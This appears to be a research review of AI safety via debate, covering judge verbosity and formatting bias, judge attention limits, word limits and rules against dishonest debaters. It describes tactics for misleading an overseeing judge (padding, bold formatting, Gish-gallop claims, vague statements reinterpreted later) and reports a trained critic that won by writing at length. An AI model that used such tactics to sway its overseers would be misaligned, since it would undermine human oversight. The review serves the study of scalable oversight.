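One programming problem shows how a rebuttal could help either side. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network with a arms of b points each. The proposer guessed a formula, a × b × (a × b + a − 1), that fitted the only sample. One critic tested it on two arms of one point each and got 6, the same as the formula, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic tested the same case and said the answer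 was 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

The true answer is 5. It takes one step to reach the first point, and an average of four more to reach the other end of a three-point line. Both the formula and the critic's arithmetic were therefore wrong. A proposer with a rebuttal could have truthfully pointed out the critic's mistake and perhaps gotten a wrong solution accepted.

### Whether the critic has to be trained too

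Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from selecting critiques and rebuttals in addition to solutions. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but picking its most damaging critique out of ten changed the result by less than the margin of error. This would make training easier, because a fixed critic takes less compute than one that learns alongside the proposer.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, training with a critic that didn't learn worked no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worked worse.

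Part of the disagreement may come from how the two experiments score a solution. With an unselected critic, Arcadia Alignment averages the judge's score over 50 critiques, so one silly critique barely changes the result. In the training runs, each solution got a single critique. A follow-up analysis on the Arcadia Alignment post found that averaging many critiques and rebuttals had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critique had little effect except on programming problems with rebuttals.

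The other likely cause is that a proposer in training can use thousands of attempts to learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas best-of-20 can only pick from solutions the model already writes. Arcadia Alignment accepts that a trained critic might matter under heavier optimization pressure. On programming problems, selecting critiques began to look useful when the debate included rebuttals and selection on the proposer was strong, but the effect was too small to separate from noise.

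Even a critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may struggle to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train one critic to label solutions right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or that the critic's arguments too rarely changed them.

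Testing deeper debates this way gets expensive quickly. Arcadia Alignment's three-speech design takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model per question, which costs roughly $500. Adding a fourth speech with 20 versions would raise the number of calls to more than a million.

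## Do longer speeches help the judge or mislead it?

Longer speeches can help or mislead the judge. Extra words let a debater quote more evidence and explain a subtle point, but many AI judges favour whichever side writes more. In the one direct test with human judges, speeches more than three times as long made no clear difference to the judges' accuracy. In a 2026 training experiment with an AI judge, a critic with no word limit learned to write at length and won almost every debate.

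### Two reasons a longer speech can win

In a hidden-passage debate, a longer speech has room for more quotations. If half of every speech is quotation, six 100-word speeches show the judge 300 words of a 5,000-word story (6%), and six 300-word speeches show 900 words (18%). The argument in the other half may help the judge less, since the AI judge in the 2024 hidden-passage experiments did better with quotations alone.

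Khan and colleagues had a model criticise each debater's draft and then asked the debater to revise it. The revised speeches won more often, but they were also much longer. Because the judge preferred longer arguments, a tendency called verbosity bias, the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved.

To see how much length mattered, they held a tournament between six debaters. Three were copies of GPT-4-Turbo and three were copies of Claude 2.1, and within each trio one aimed for 100 words a speech, one for 200 and one for 300. They argued over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each debater received an Elo rating, the scale used in chess, on which a debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

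1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64% of the time. Ratings rose with the word count.

The tournament doesn't quite support Khan and colleagues' conclusion that the judge preferred longer speeches to shorter, more truthful ones. Every debater defended both right and wrong answers, so a high rating means the debater was persuasive on both sides, and the ratings don't show whether the judge made more mistakes. Longer speeches may also have deserved some of their advantage, since a 300-word speech has room for more quotations from a story the judge can't read.

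### Why win rates can't separate evidence from bias

More matches would not have settled the question. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that a judge's verdicts alone can't separate the quality of long answers from a bias towards them. Leaving out a term for the order of the answers, they write the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B + c(x_A − x_B)).

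Here q is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the strength of the bias. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability.

Suppose A is elaborate, B is terse, and the judge picks A 73% of the time, which is σ(1). A might be better by 1, with no bias (c = 0). The two might be equally good, with c = 1. Or A might be worse by 1, with c = 2. The same trade-off between quality and bias works for every pair, so all three explanations predict the same verdicts in every comparison. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons therefore did not help the researchers tell which explanation was right.

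An experimenter can avoid the problem by writing the same content at two lengths, or by using answers of known quality. For most of their tests, Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements, then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some of the answers. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini picked the more elaborate one every time. Obvious filler counted against an answer, so the bias is towards text that looks substantial, which a skilled debater can easily write.

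### Do current AI judges still show the bias?

Among the fifteen judges that Xu and colleagues tested, the bias was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. This is a problem for debate, which needs a judge weaker than the debaters. They estimated the bias, c, at +1.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Kenton and colleagues used as their judge in 2026, and at +1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker judge in the other group's training experiment that year. Leaving aside any effect of answer order, these judges would pick the more elaborate of two equally good answers about 79% and 86% of the time, respectively.

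A bias of that size could cancel most of a real advantage. Suppose the honest debater wins 80% of the time, or σ(1.39), when both speeches are equally elaborate. If only the dishonest debater elaborates, the honest win rate drops to σ(1.39 − 1.32), or about 52%. The exact figures may not carry over to debate, because debate speeches are not lists of factual statements. Still, a difference in length between the two sides is more likely to mislead the judge than long speeches from both.

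Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no verbosity bias. They tested 21 judges, including the leading models of spring 2026, on 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They caution that they used one set of instructions and one measure, and switched off the models' private reasoning.

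Their measure is probably not sensitive enough to detect the bias. GPT-4o-mini had the highest correlation in the group, a practically zero 0.010, yet it always chose the elaborate answer in the other test. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used a more controlled method and also found a clear bias in some judges. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other without being better, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

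| Judge | Preference for the padded answer, Soumik | Correlation of length with verdict, Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The three judges that preferred padding have the lowest correlations, so the two columns can't be measuring the same thing. In ordinary chatbot answers, length varies along with accuracy, tone and much else, which may hide the preference for padding. With only 50 pairs, a small score could be chance. Claude's −0.12 means it preferred the shorter answer in just six more pairs than the longer one.

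Soumik also gave the judges 25 pairs, each with a complete answer and the same answer cut short. Each of the five judges picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. A judge can therefore reward both padding and real content, and a debater who writes more may benefit from both.

Other tests from late 2026 also suggest that the bias persists but varies by judge. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, when the judges picked a winner where human annotators had called a tie, they chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured long answers more than people did. Small judges don't necessarily share this bias, since Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured long answers slightly less than people did.

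In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked answers to medical questions, and answers twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher. In six-turn conversations, the difference was three places. These figures are weaker evidence of bias, because a longer medical answer may be more thorough.

Models that evaluate answers can also be biased toward shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests of reward models, which score answers during training by predicting what people would prefer. The models had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to school mathematics problems. An older model was correct 84% of the time when the right solution was verbose and 50% of the time when it was concise. Four newer models were correct 75% to 85% of the time when the right solution was concise and 56% to 71% of the time when it was verbose. A judge with the newer models' bias would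 put an honest debater who needs a long explanation at a disadvantage.

AI judges may also understand long arguments less well. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared AI models' rankings of arguments from Debatepedia, an online collection of debates, with rankings calculated from which arguments support or attack each other. With simple instructions, the models did best on short arguments and worse on longer ones, but recovered slightly on the longest quarter. They did well at every length when given worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

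### Short and long speeches with human judges

Khan and colleagues tested speech length on people in November 2023, while preparing for their main human trial. Experiment 5 compared debates with speeches of 80 to 110 words to debates with speeches of 300 to 350 words. Over three rounds, the shorter transcripts came to 480 to 660 words, or about two to three minutes of reading, and the longer ones to 1,800 to 2,100 words, or about eight to nine minutes. Both sides had the same limits, so a bias towards the longer speech should have mostly cancelled out, and the comparison mainly tests whether extra material helps.

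Longer speeches don't seem to have helped the judge much. Across all the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, human judges were right in 86% to 92% of static debates, with speeches of 80 to 350 words.

The experiment was too small to measure a difference of that size. It had 32 questions and 578 judgements, divided between two lengths and between debate and consultancy. If the division was even, each average rests on about 145 judgements, and the gap between two averages has a margin of error of seven or eight points. The real margin is wider because many judges answered the same few questions. The researchers would have needed about 1,600 judgements at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 88% to 91%.

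There was also little room for improvement. In earlier research, people who could read the stories answered 89% of the difficult questions correctly. Khan and colleagues expected a higher figure on their own selection, which left out ambiguous questions. If a short debate already gets judges close to that level, tripling its length adds about six minutes of reading and can improve accuracy only slightly. Longer speeches might help more on questions where short debates leave judges confused.

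In Experiment 5, debaters and consultants had the same limit per speech, so a debate transcript was twice as long as a consultancy transcript. Debate might have won simply because the judge had more to read. Experiment 6 doubled the consultant's limit to make the maximum transcript lengths equal, and debate still won. The researchers kept these limits for their main trial.

This experiment was even smaller, with 16 questions and 318 judgements. The main trial is better evidence, since it was three times as large, and it gave debate a ten-point lead. Matching total words isn't a perfect control either, because it also gives a dishonest consultant more space. But debate did better both when the speeches were equally long and when the transcripts were, so neither speech length nor transcript length explains its advantage.

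### Why the critic needed a word limit

Unequal length is harder to avoid in training, because a debater can learn that long speeches win. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues let the critic write as much as it liked. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. Most of the solutions were probably correct, so the judge must have rejected many good ones. The proposer gets little feedback on its mathematics if it loses almost every time, whether its solution is right or wrong.

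The researchers blamed the judge's verbosity bias and limited the critique's length. They ran three experiments, with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and a fourth with different instructions for the critic. Peak accuracy was similar in all four, so they pooled them for the comparison with solution-only training.

The "similar" results don't rule out small effects. The four runs varied about as much as three solution-only runs that differed only in their random seeds. The whole benefit of having a critic was about two percentage points, so a one-point difference between limits could easily have been missed. Kenton and colleagues tested no limit above 150 words, and the critic may start to dominate anywhere between 150 words and no limit. At 150 words it was already more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the debates, although the proposer's accuracy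 stayed about the same.

In one transcript, a critic refuted a wrong answer to a math problem within 100 words. The six ratios between three positive numbers had to add up to 8. The ratios formed two groups of three, and the task was to find the smallest possible product of the two groups' totals. The proposer answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The proposer's answer depended on a cubic equation having three positive solutions. In about 75 words, the critic pointed out that the equation has only one real solution at the value the proposer used, so no three numbers could give that answer. The judge agreed and rejected the solution.

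The critic could be brief because the mistake was at a single step and the judge could work through the rest. The critic didn't explain why the equation has only one solution or give the right answer. A mistake that depends on several steps together would be harder to explain in the same space. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and would like to find a less restrictive way to balance the game.

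Limiting the solution may do more harm than limiting the critique. In another run, without a critic, the researchers made the proposer write its solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit, and penalised violations. They hoped that short steps would be easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that meeting the format took effort away from the mathematics.

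### How researchers enforce a limit

The simplest way to limit a speech is to tell the debater how long it should be, as Carro and colleagues did with their 100-word limit. But models differ in how closely they follow such instructions. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to its target, while Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words too many. The same instruction can therefore give one debater longer speeches than the other. Debaters may also ignore the limit when they have other instructions to follow. When a critic gave them five points of advice on a draft, they followed all five and ignored the word limit, so the researchers reduced the advice to two points.

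In their main experiments, they also asked debaters for 100 words and accepted only drafts of 70 to 150. For consultants, the target was 200 words and the accepted range was 140 to 300. To get enough valid drafts, the program generated three for every one it needed, so choosing the best of 16 speeches required 48 drafts.

Rejecting speeches outside the range of 70 to 150 words changes which arguments the judge sees. It discards a strong argument that takes 160 words, and it forces a debater with one decisive quotation to pad a 40-word speech to 70. A model that often overruns also loses more drafts. A judge biased toward length can still reward the longer side, since a 150-word speech is more than twice as long as a 70-word one. In practice, GPT-4-Turbo's speeches clustered around 100 words, so a typical three-round debate is about 600 words long, compared with a maximum of 900.

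If too few drafts fell within the range, the program also used drafts outside it, cutting any that were too long and adding a note that the speech had been truncated. Truncation enforces the maximum length, but it can remove the conclusion of an argument or change the meaning of a quotation. If the cut fell inside a quotation, the program closed the quotation marks so that the checking tool could still verify the remaining words. For example, if a character in the story says "I trusted him until he sold the map" and the cut leaves only "I trusted him", the judge still sees the quotation marked as genuine.

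Researchers can also penalize long speeches during training. Kenton and colleagues told debaters not to exceed the word limit and reduced their reward in proportion to the number of extra words. This avoids cutting a speech off in the middle, and the model can learn to fit its argument within the limit. But a debater will still exceed the limit if the extra words win enough votes to outweigh the penalty.

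Whether critics keep to the limit then depends on the size of the penalty. With eight votes per debate, each vote is worth 0.125. If the penalty were 0.001 a word, a critic that went 100 words over the limit would lose 0.1, and would still come out ahead if this won it one more vote. At 0.01 a word, the extra vote would offset only 12 words.

### When equal limits are not neutral

Giving both sides the same word limit keeps either from winning just because it wrote more, but the limit may still affect them unequally. One debater may be able to make its case in a sentence while the other needs a paragraph to answer it. A 50-word limit then barely restricts the first debater but cuts out much of the second's answer.

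In proposer-critic debate, it is unclear what an equal word limit would mean. The training runs did not cap the solution's length, so the proposer could write much more in total. But the critic dominated when neither side had a cap, so using word counts to decide which side to restrict would have led to the wrong choice.

Mathematics also complicates word counts. The cubic equation in the critic's transcript counts as one word if it has no spaces and eleven if there is a space around every plus, minus and equals sign. A debater could fit more into a word limit by leaving out the spaces.

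A word limit also doesn't address formatting, which swayed some judges more than length did. Soumik showed the same five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. On the same scale as before, where 0 means no preference, four of the judges scored between +0.40 and +0.76 in favour of the formatted version, and GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two people who read 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time on average, while four of the AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The 150-word critic's bold text may have been an attempt to exploit this preference. Stripping the formatting from every speech before the judge reads it would remove that advantage without removing any words from either side's speech.

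## Do judges tire or lose track in long debates?

Researchers often give tiredness as a reason for keeping debates short, but they have seldom measured it. Human judges sometimes miss a point in the transcript. In the two studies that counted these misses, they contributed to a wrong verdict in about 3% and 6% of debates. Neither study tested whether this happens more often in longer debates. AI judges don't tire, and the strongest can read texts far longer than any debate with little loss of accuracy. Weaker AI judges, the kind debate is meant for, can lose track in much shorter texts.

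Most limits on debate length are precautions. Carro and colleagues capped speeches at 100 words to hold their judges' attention, and allowed only 50 words a turn when people discussed a debate with two AI models afterwards. Michael and colleagues justified their penalty for extra rounds by saying that judges have limited time and attention.

### What human judges missed

Khan and colleagues analysed the 161 wrong verdicts in their main human trial and labelled each one with every cause that seemed to apply. One label, inattentiveness, covered judges who misread the debate or missed key evidence. Another covered debates that even an attentive judge would find hard to follow. Michael and colleagues had earlier labelled their own judges' mistakes in a similar way.

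| Study and format | Wrong verdicts | Errors involving inattention | Errors where the session was confusing | Inattention errors as a share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 12% | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 22% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Michael and colleagues, debate | 16% | 38% | 4% | 6% |
| Michael and colleagues, consultancy | 26% | 20% | 4% | 5% |

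Errors from inattention account for nearly the same share of all verdicts in debate and consultancy in both studies. They make up a larger share of errors in debate because debate produces fewer errors overall. Following two opponents doesn't seem to strain judges' attention much more than following one adviser.

The 25% represents only about 15 debates, and the 38% only nine. The percentages also leave out inattentive judges who still picked the right answer. If inattentive judges are right at least half the time, the true rate of inattention is at least double the figures in the last column.

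In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the honest side's poor choice of quotations figured in 67% of debate errors, or about 8% of all debates. Inattentive judges were a much rarer problem, and confusing debates were rarer still. If an extra round let the honest debater repair a quarter of the cases involving poor quotations, accuracy would rise by two points, and errors from inattention would have to grow from 3% of debates to 5% to cancel the gain. Nobody knows whether an extra round would have either effect, but the comparison shows that it could improve accuracy even if judges became a little less attentive.

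### What judges said about length

In Khan and colleagues' survey of 16 judges, 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. Nine (56%) said longer speeches were easier to judge, and six saw no difference. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round. Thirteen said they relied mostly on quotations.

These answers suggest that three rounds didn't exhaust the judges. They are weaker evidence that more rounds would make judges more accurate, because after their training the judges never learned which of their verdicts were right. A longer speech can feel easier to judge because it leaves fewer questions open, whether or not it is true. The judges also earned $35 an hour, so they were paid for the extra time a longer debate took. The researchers had not yet enforced word limits when the judges took the survey, so "longer" meant longer than whatever the models wrote.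 The experiment that followed found no clear gain from speeches of more than 300 words.

People are also poor at noticing what sways them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one three-round debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or an extra supporting reason. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side. Afterwards, only 30% of participants could tell which side had used a technique like this, and 11% could name it. A judge's statement that they never decide after one round may be unreliable for the same reason. Michael and colleagues' judges had to state a probability after every round, which better records when someone makes up their mind. Some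 of them did stop after one round.

### Checking that people read the debate

Liu and colleagues took more care than most to make sure that judges read everything. Participants had to keep each speech on screen for a minimum time and mark it as read before they could see the next. The researchers then excluded 31 of 400 people (8%) for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. Each person judged a single debate in a session of about 15 minutes, so some paid readers don't read carefully even when they haven't been worn out by a long series of debates.

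In the same study, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. If judges had been forgetting the early speeches, the second speaker should have benefited. But the experiment used only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the gap could also mean that one pair of stories was easier.

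Judges' accuracy also varied with what they focused on. Those who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as a suspect's motive. Better reasoners may be more likely to look for physical evidence, but the gap still suggests that a judge can read the whole debate and go wrong by focusing on less useful details.

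### Tiring over many debates

Judges may also tire over a series of debates, even if each one is short. Khan and colleagues' judges spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each. A 900-word transcript takes four minutes to read. They spent the rest of the time thinking, writing an explanation and, in some sessions, questioning the debaters. In the main trial, each judge had 47 questions spread over four weeks, which is less than two hours a week at nine minutes per question.

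Rahman and colleagues' judges completed an average of 8.8 debates each, a little over an hour and a half in total. This is light compared with a full-time job labelling data for AI training. Khan and colleagues randomised the order of each judge's questions, so anyone with their data could check whether accuracy fell towards the end of a batch.

Readers outside debate can cope with far longer texts. People who read whole QuALITY stories with no time limit, which takes about 22 minutes, answered 89% of the hard questions correctly. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the text got those questions wrong. This result applies only partly to debate, because a story is a single connected account that the reader can search again for the answer, while a debate judge has to keep two conflicting accounts in mind and decide which to trust. It also doesn't show how well people do after reading many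 stories in a day.

Courts are a closer parallel, since jurors must also choose between two advocates. According to Michael and colleagues, critics complain that adversarial trials become so long and costly that many cases end in plea bargains instead. But that complaint is about expense, and is little evidence of whether jurors lose track of the arguments.

### Why an AI judge's lapses aren't fatigue

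People do worse when they are tired from earlier work, and rest helps. An AI model normally starts each debate with no memory of the previous one, so it judges the thousandth as well as the first. Its lapses come from the text it is given, so a break would not help.

A language model reads by dividing its *attention* among *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It gives each token a score, and the share of attention that goes to the decisive evidence is

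a = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(sⱼ)),

where s is the score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. Suppose the evidence scores 10, and there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens that score 0. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the evidence still gets 22,000 / 23,000, or 96% of the attention. Now add one rival statement that also scores 10. The evidence's share drops to 49%. Real models combine many such calculations, but the example shows why one contradiction can matter more than a thousand words of padding.

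Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether five small open models could find a sentence giving the "secret code" of something, such as a river, in a longer text. With neutral padding, one of the models still got at least 96% right at 32,000 tokens. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the range of a typical debate, the models were right 97% to 100% of the time when no other sentence gave a different code for the same thing, but only 25% to 52% of the time when at least one did.

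Debates also contain many rival statements, but nothing in this test marked one code as the true one. Even a perfect reader could only have guessed between them, and with one rival would have been right half the time. The experiment is good evidence that length alone does little harm when a model has to look up a fact. It is weaker evidence about a judge that has reasons for preferring one claim, such as a quotation that software has verified.

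### How AI judges cope with longer texts

Tests of AI judges on long material give mixed results. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared judges on inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was about 81% accurate at every length. Kev-4B, a small model that decides without writing out its reasoning, matched the large models at 4,000 tokens with 78% accuracy, but its accuracy fell by about 20 points at 8,000.

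*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six sets of long AI-written texts. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of the sets. On a fourth, it was highest at moderate lengths, and on a fifth, some judges did better with longer texts. The researchers grouped texts by their natural length, and longer texts may be harder to judge for other reasons, so the declines don't prove that length was the cause.

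The position of the evidence can also matter. In *General Decision Models* (2026), all three models tested were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle of a text of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. If the same held for debates, an AI judge would tend to neglect the second of three rounds, when the debaters first answer each other. Nobody has tested this at the length of a debate.

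*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant text to two sets of questions. Accuracy fell clearly on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from different passages, but stayed fairly stable on SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer. Judging a debate is more like HotpotQA, because the judge has to match a rebuttal to an earlier claim.

Two other findings look more like human tiredness. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested how models solve problems when unrelated material comes first. A few hundred extra tokens cut the length of one model's reasoning by 18%, and longer additions cut it by half. Earlier turns of conversation also shortened it. The added text lowered accuracy mainly on medium and hard problems. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that leading models doing long searches gave up, or offered answers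 they were unsure of, well before they reached their context limits. Neither study involved judging, but a judge that reasons less about a hard case because the transcript is long would be a problem for debate.

### How long debates are by comparison

A three-round debate at the usual 900-word limit is about 1,250 tokens, much shorter than most of the texts in these tests.

| Source | Task | Input length in tokens | Result |
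|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Judging a three-round debate | Up to about 1,250 | 76% correct (GPT-4-Turbo) |
| To Jev or Not to Jev | Judging long inputs | 4,000 to 64,000 | GPT-5.6 steady; Kev-4B down about 20 points by 8,000 |
| General Decision Models | Questions about long texts | 4,000–8,000, then about 20,000 | Jev, a decision model, fell from 93.5% to 74.5% |
| Useful Memories | Grid puzzles with unrelated puzzles added | 99,000, then 790,000 | GPT-5.5 down 2.2 points, GPT-5.4 down 3.6 |

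The last row comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), and neither decline in that row was statistically significant. The length of a debate alone should therefore not be a problem for strong 2026 models.

The best evidence on weaker judges comes from Khan and colleagues, who put examples of other judged debates before the one the judge had to decide. Each example was under 1,600 tokens, so four of them could make the input several times longer without adding any argument about the question. GPT-4-Turbo became about six points more accurate with two to four examples, presumably because they showed it how to judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate as the number of examples grew. It was also the judge whose accuracy fell in debates of more than two rounds, so length may explain part of that fall.

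Letting a judge ask questions made no difference to people's accuracy. In another of Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters between rounds, and AI judges that read those transcripts were less accurate than AI judges that read debates without questions.

At 150 words a speech, a debate would need about ten rounds to reach 4,000 tokens, the shortest input in the long-judging test, and 19 rounds to reach the length at which Kev-4B did badly. Proposer-critic debates could reach these lengths in far fewer rounds, because the judge also has to read the program or proof, which adds many tokens when it is long.

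## Do word limits help or hinder a dishonest debater?

Word limits can help or hinder a dishonest debater. A tight limit stops them from burying an error in a long speech, but it also favours the side that needs fewer words, and a false claim usually takes fewer words to make than to refute. Changing the limit hardly affects that imbalance. The outcome depends more on whether the honest debater can find the error and how the judge responds once it is exposed.

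### The cost of making a claim and refuting it

A 100-word speech has room for perhaps six sentences, so a false one is fairly easy to spot. The limit also keeps a debater from winning just by writing more, as the critic with no word limit did in Kenton and colleagues' study.

Word limits can help a dishonest debater because a false claim often takes fewer words to make than to disprove. "This company has never made a profit" takes seven words, while disproving it means naming a year, giving a figure and citing its source. A debater who doesn't care about the truth can fill a speech with such claims, a tactic sometimes called the Gish gallop, and the opponent runs out of words before answering them all.

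The table shows a hypothetical calculation, not an experimental finding. In it, a false claim takes 15 words, a refutation takes 50, and each side uses one whole speech for its task.

| Words per speech | False claims made | Claims refuted | Claims left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 150 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 300 | 20 | 6 | 14 |

Doubling the limit from 150 words to 300 does not change the share of claims the honest side can answer. If a claim takes *a* words, a refutation takes *r* words and the limit is *W*, the dishonest side makes *W/a* claims and the honest side answers *W/r* of them. The share answered is *a/r*, or 30% here, which does not depend on *W*.

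The limit does matter when it is too short for a single refutation, because then the honest side can't answer anything. For example, the cubic equation critique described earlier would not have fitted within a 50-word limit.

Extra rounds don't close the gap between false claims and refutations if the dishonest debater keeps making new claims. Suppose both debaters speak simultaneously in each round, and each speech has 150 words, enough for 10 false claims or three refutations. If the honest debater spends its first speech on its own case and the rest on refutations, there are 30 false claims and six refutations after three rounds, and 50 false claims and 12 refutations after five.

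If the dishonest side makes no new claims after its opening speech, the honest side needs 500 words to answer all ten false claims and finishes in round five. If the judge rules against a debater as soon as one of its claims is shown to be false, the debate can end after two rounds. Making ten false claims is then a bad strategy, because each one gives the opponent another chance to win.

Judges don't reliably work this way. Some that Elasky and colleagues tested treated speeches as testimony, and a judge that does this may count a refutation as just another opinion.

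The length of a refutation also depends on the task. In hidden-passage debates, the quotation checker exposes invented quotations, so the honest side needs no words to refute them. On a programming problem, a refutation can be as short as one input and the correct output. Explaining why a real quotation is misleading takes many more words, and an honest debater who chooses poor evidence, as many did in Khan and colleagues' trial, will waste words on any task.

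### Rules that narrow the dispute

Extra rounds are most useful when each one narrows the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example in which one AI submits a large set of changes to a program and another reviews them. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it through that input. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library, saying the library doesn't behave as the first AI claims. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program runs on a different version, so the judge only has to check which version is installed.

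Debate rules can make debaters narrow their dispute to a single claim, even if they would prefer not to, and each speech can then be short. *Debate update* (2020) describes rules of this kind that Barnes and Christiano developed while testing debates between people, mainly on physics questions. In each round, the debaters state their claims and object to each other's. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so a debater who makes ten false claims can lose on any one of them.

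The dishonest debaters found ways around earlier versions of these rules, and some of their methods used up rounds. When the rules picked a debater at random to choose the next claim, the dishonest side could keep steering the debate back to the same question, so it never reached a point the judge could settle. Barnes and Christiano responded by requiring a debater to give up a small part of its score to choose the next claim. If neither side is willing to do so, the debate ends.

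Another trick was for a dishonest debater to make a vague statement early and later pick whichever meaning was most convenient. A short word limit probably encourages this, since a vague sentence is usually shorter than a precise one. To counter the trick, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate went afterwards, so it can't adjust its answer to suit.

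A dishonest debater could also mislead the judge using only true claims. The honest debater had to pick a claim to dispute, but none was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer that round's claims supported, so that the honest debater could dispute the overall impression.

Most experiments use free-form debate, which has no such rules. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format.

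### A judge who can check only a few claims

A 2026 experiment tested debates in which the judge could check only a few claims. The experimenter had an AI model write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model, read the descriptions and debated each question for three rounds.

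The judge saw only the debate. Before deciding, it could ask a set number of questions of an "oracle", another copy of the model that could read the description. It had to ask whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the oracle answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experimenter ran three debates per question, 318 in all, and used two judges, the same 70B model and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The table shows the honest debater's win rate.

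| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 91.2% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 90.6% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| 20 (39 debates) | 100% | — |

Both judges did worst with two checks, scoring 7.5 points lower than with none. For the 70B judge, this meant 30 wrong verdicts instead of six, which is unlikely to be chance. The smaller judge's drop with one check could easily be chance. The perfect score with 20 checks also means little, because a judge that errs 1.9% of the time would get 39 debates in a row right almost half the time.

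The experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without checks but wrong with them. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes came from checking a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. When the oracle confirmed the claim, the judge decided that the dishonest side had the better case. About 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes began when it checked a true claim by the honest debater and the oracle wrongly called it false. One judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that it had paid and mentioned no dispute, but the oracle answered "no".

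The experimenter regarded the oracle's mistakes as a flaw in the design, and a better oracle might remove them. But they show a danger in letting one exposed falsehood decide a debate. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, for example, a judge who checks five true claims by an honest debater will see at least one rejection in 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of debates.

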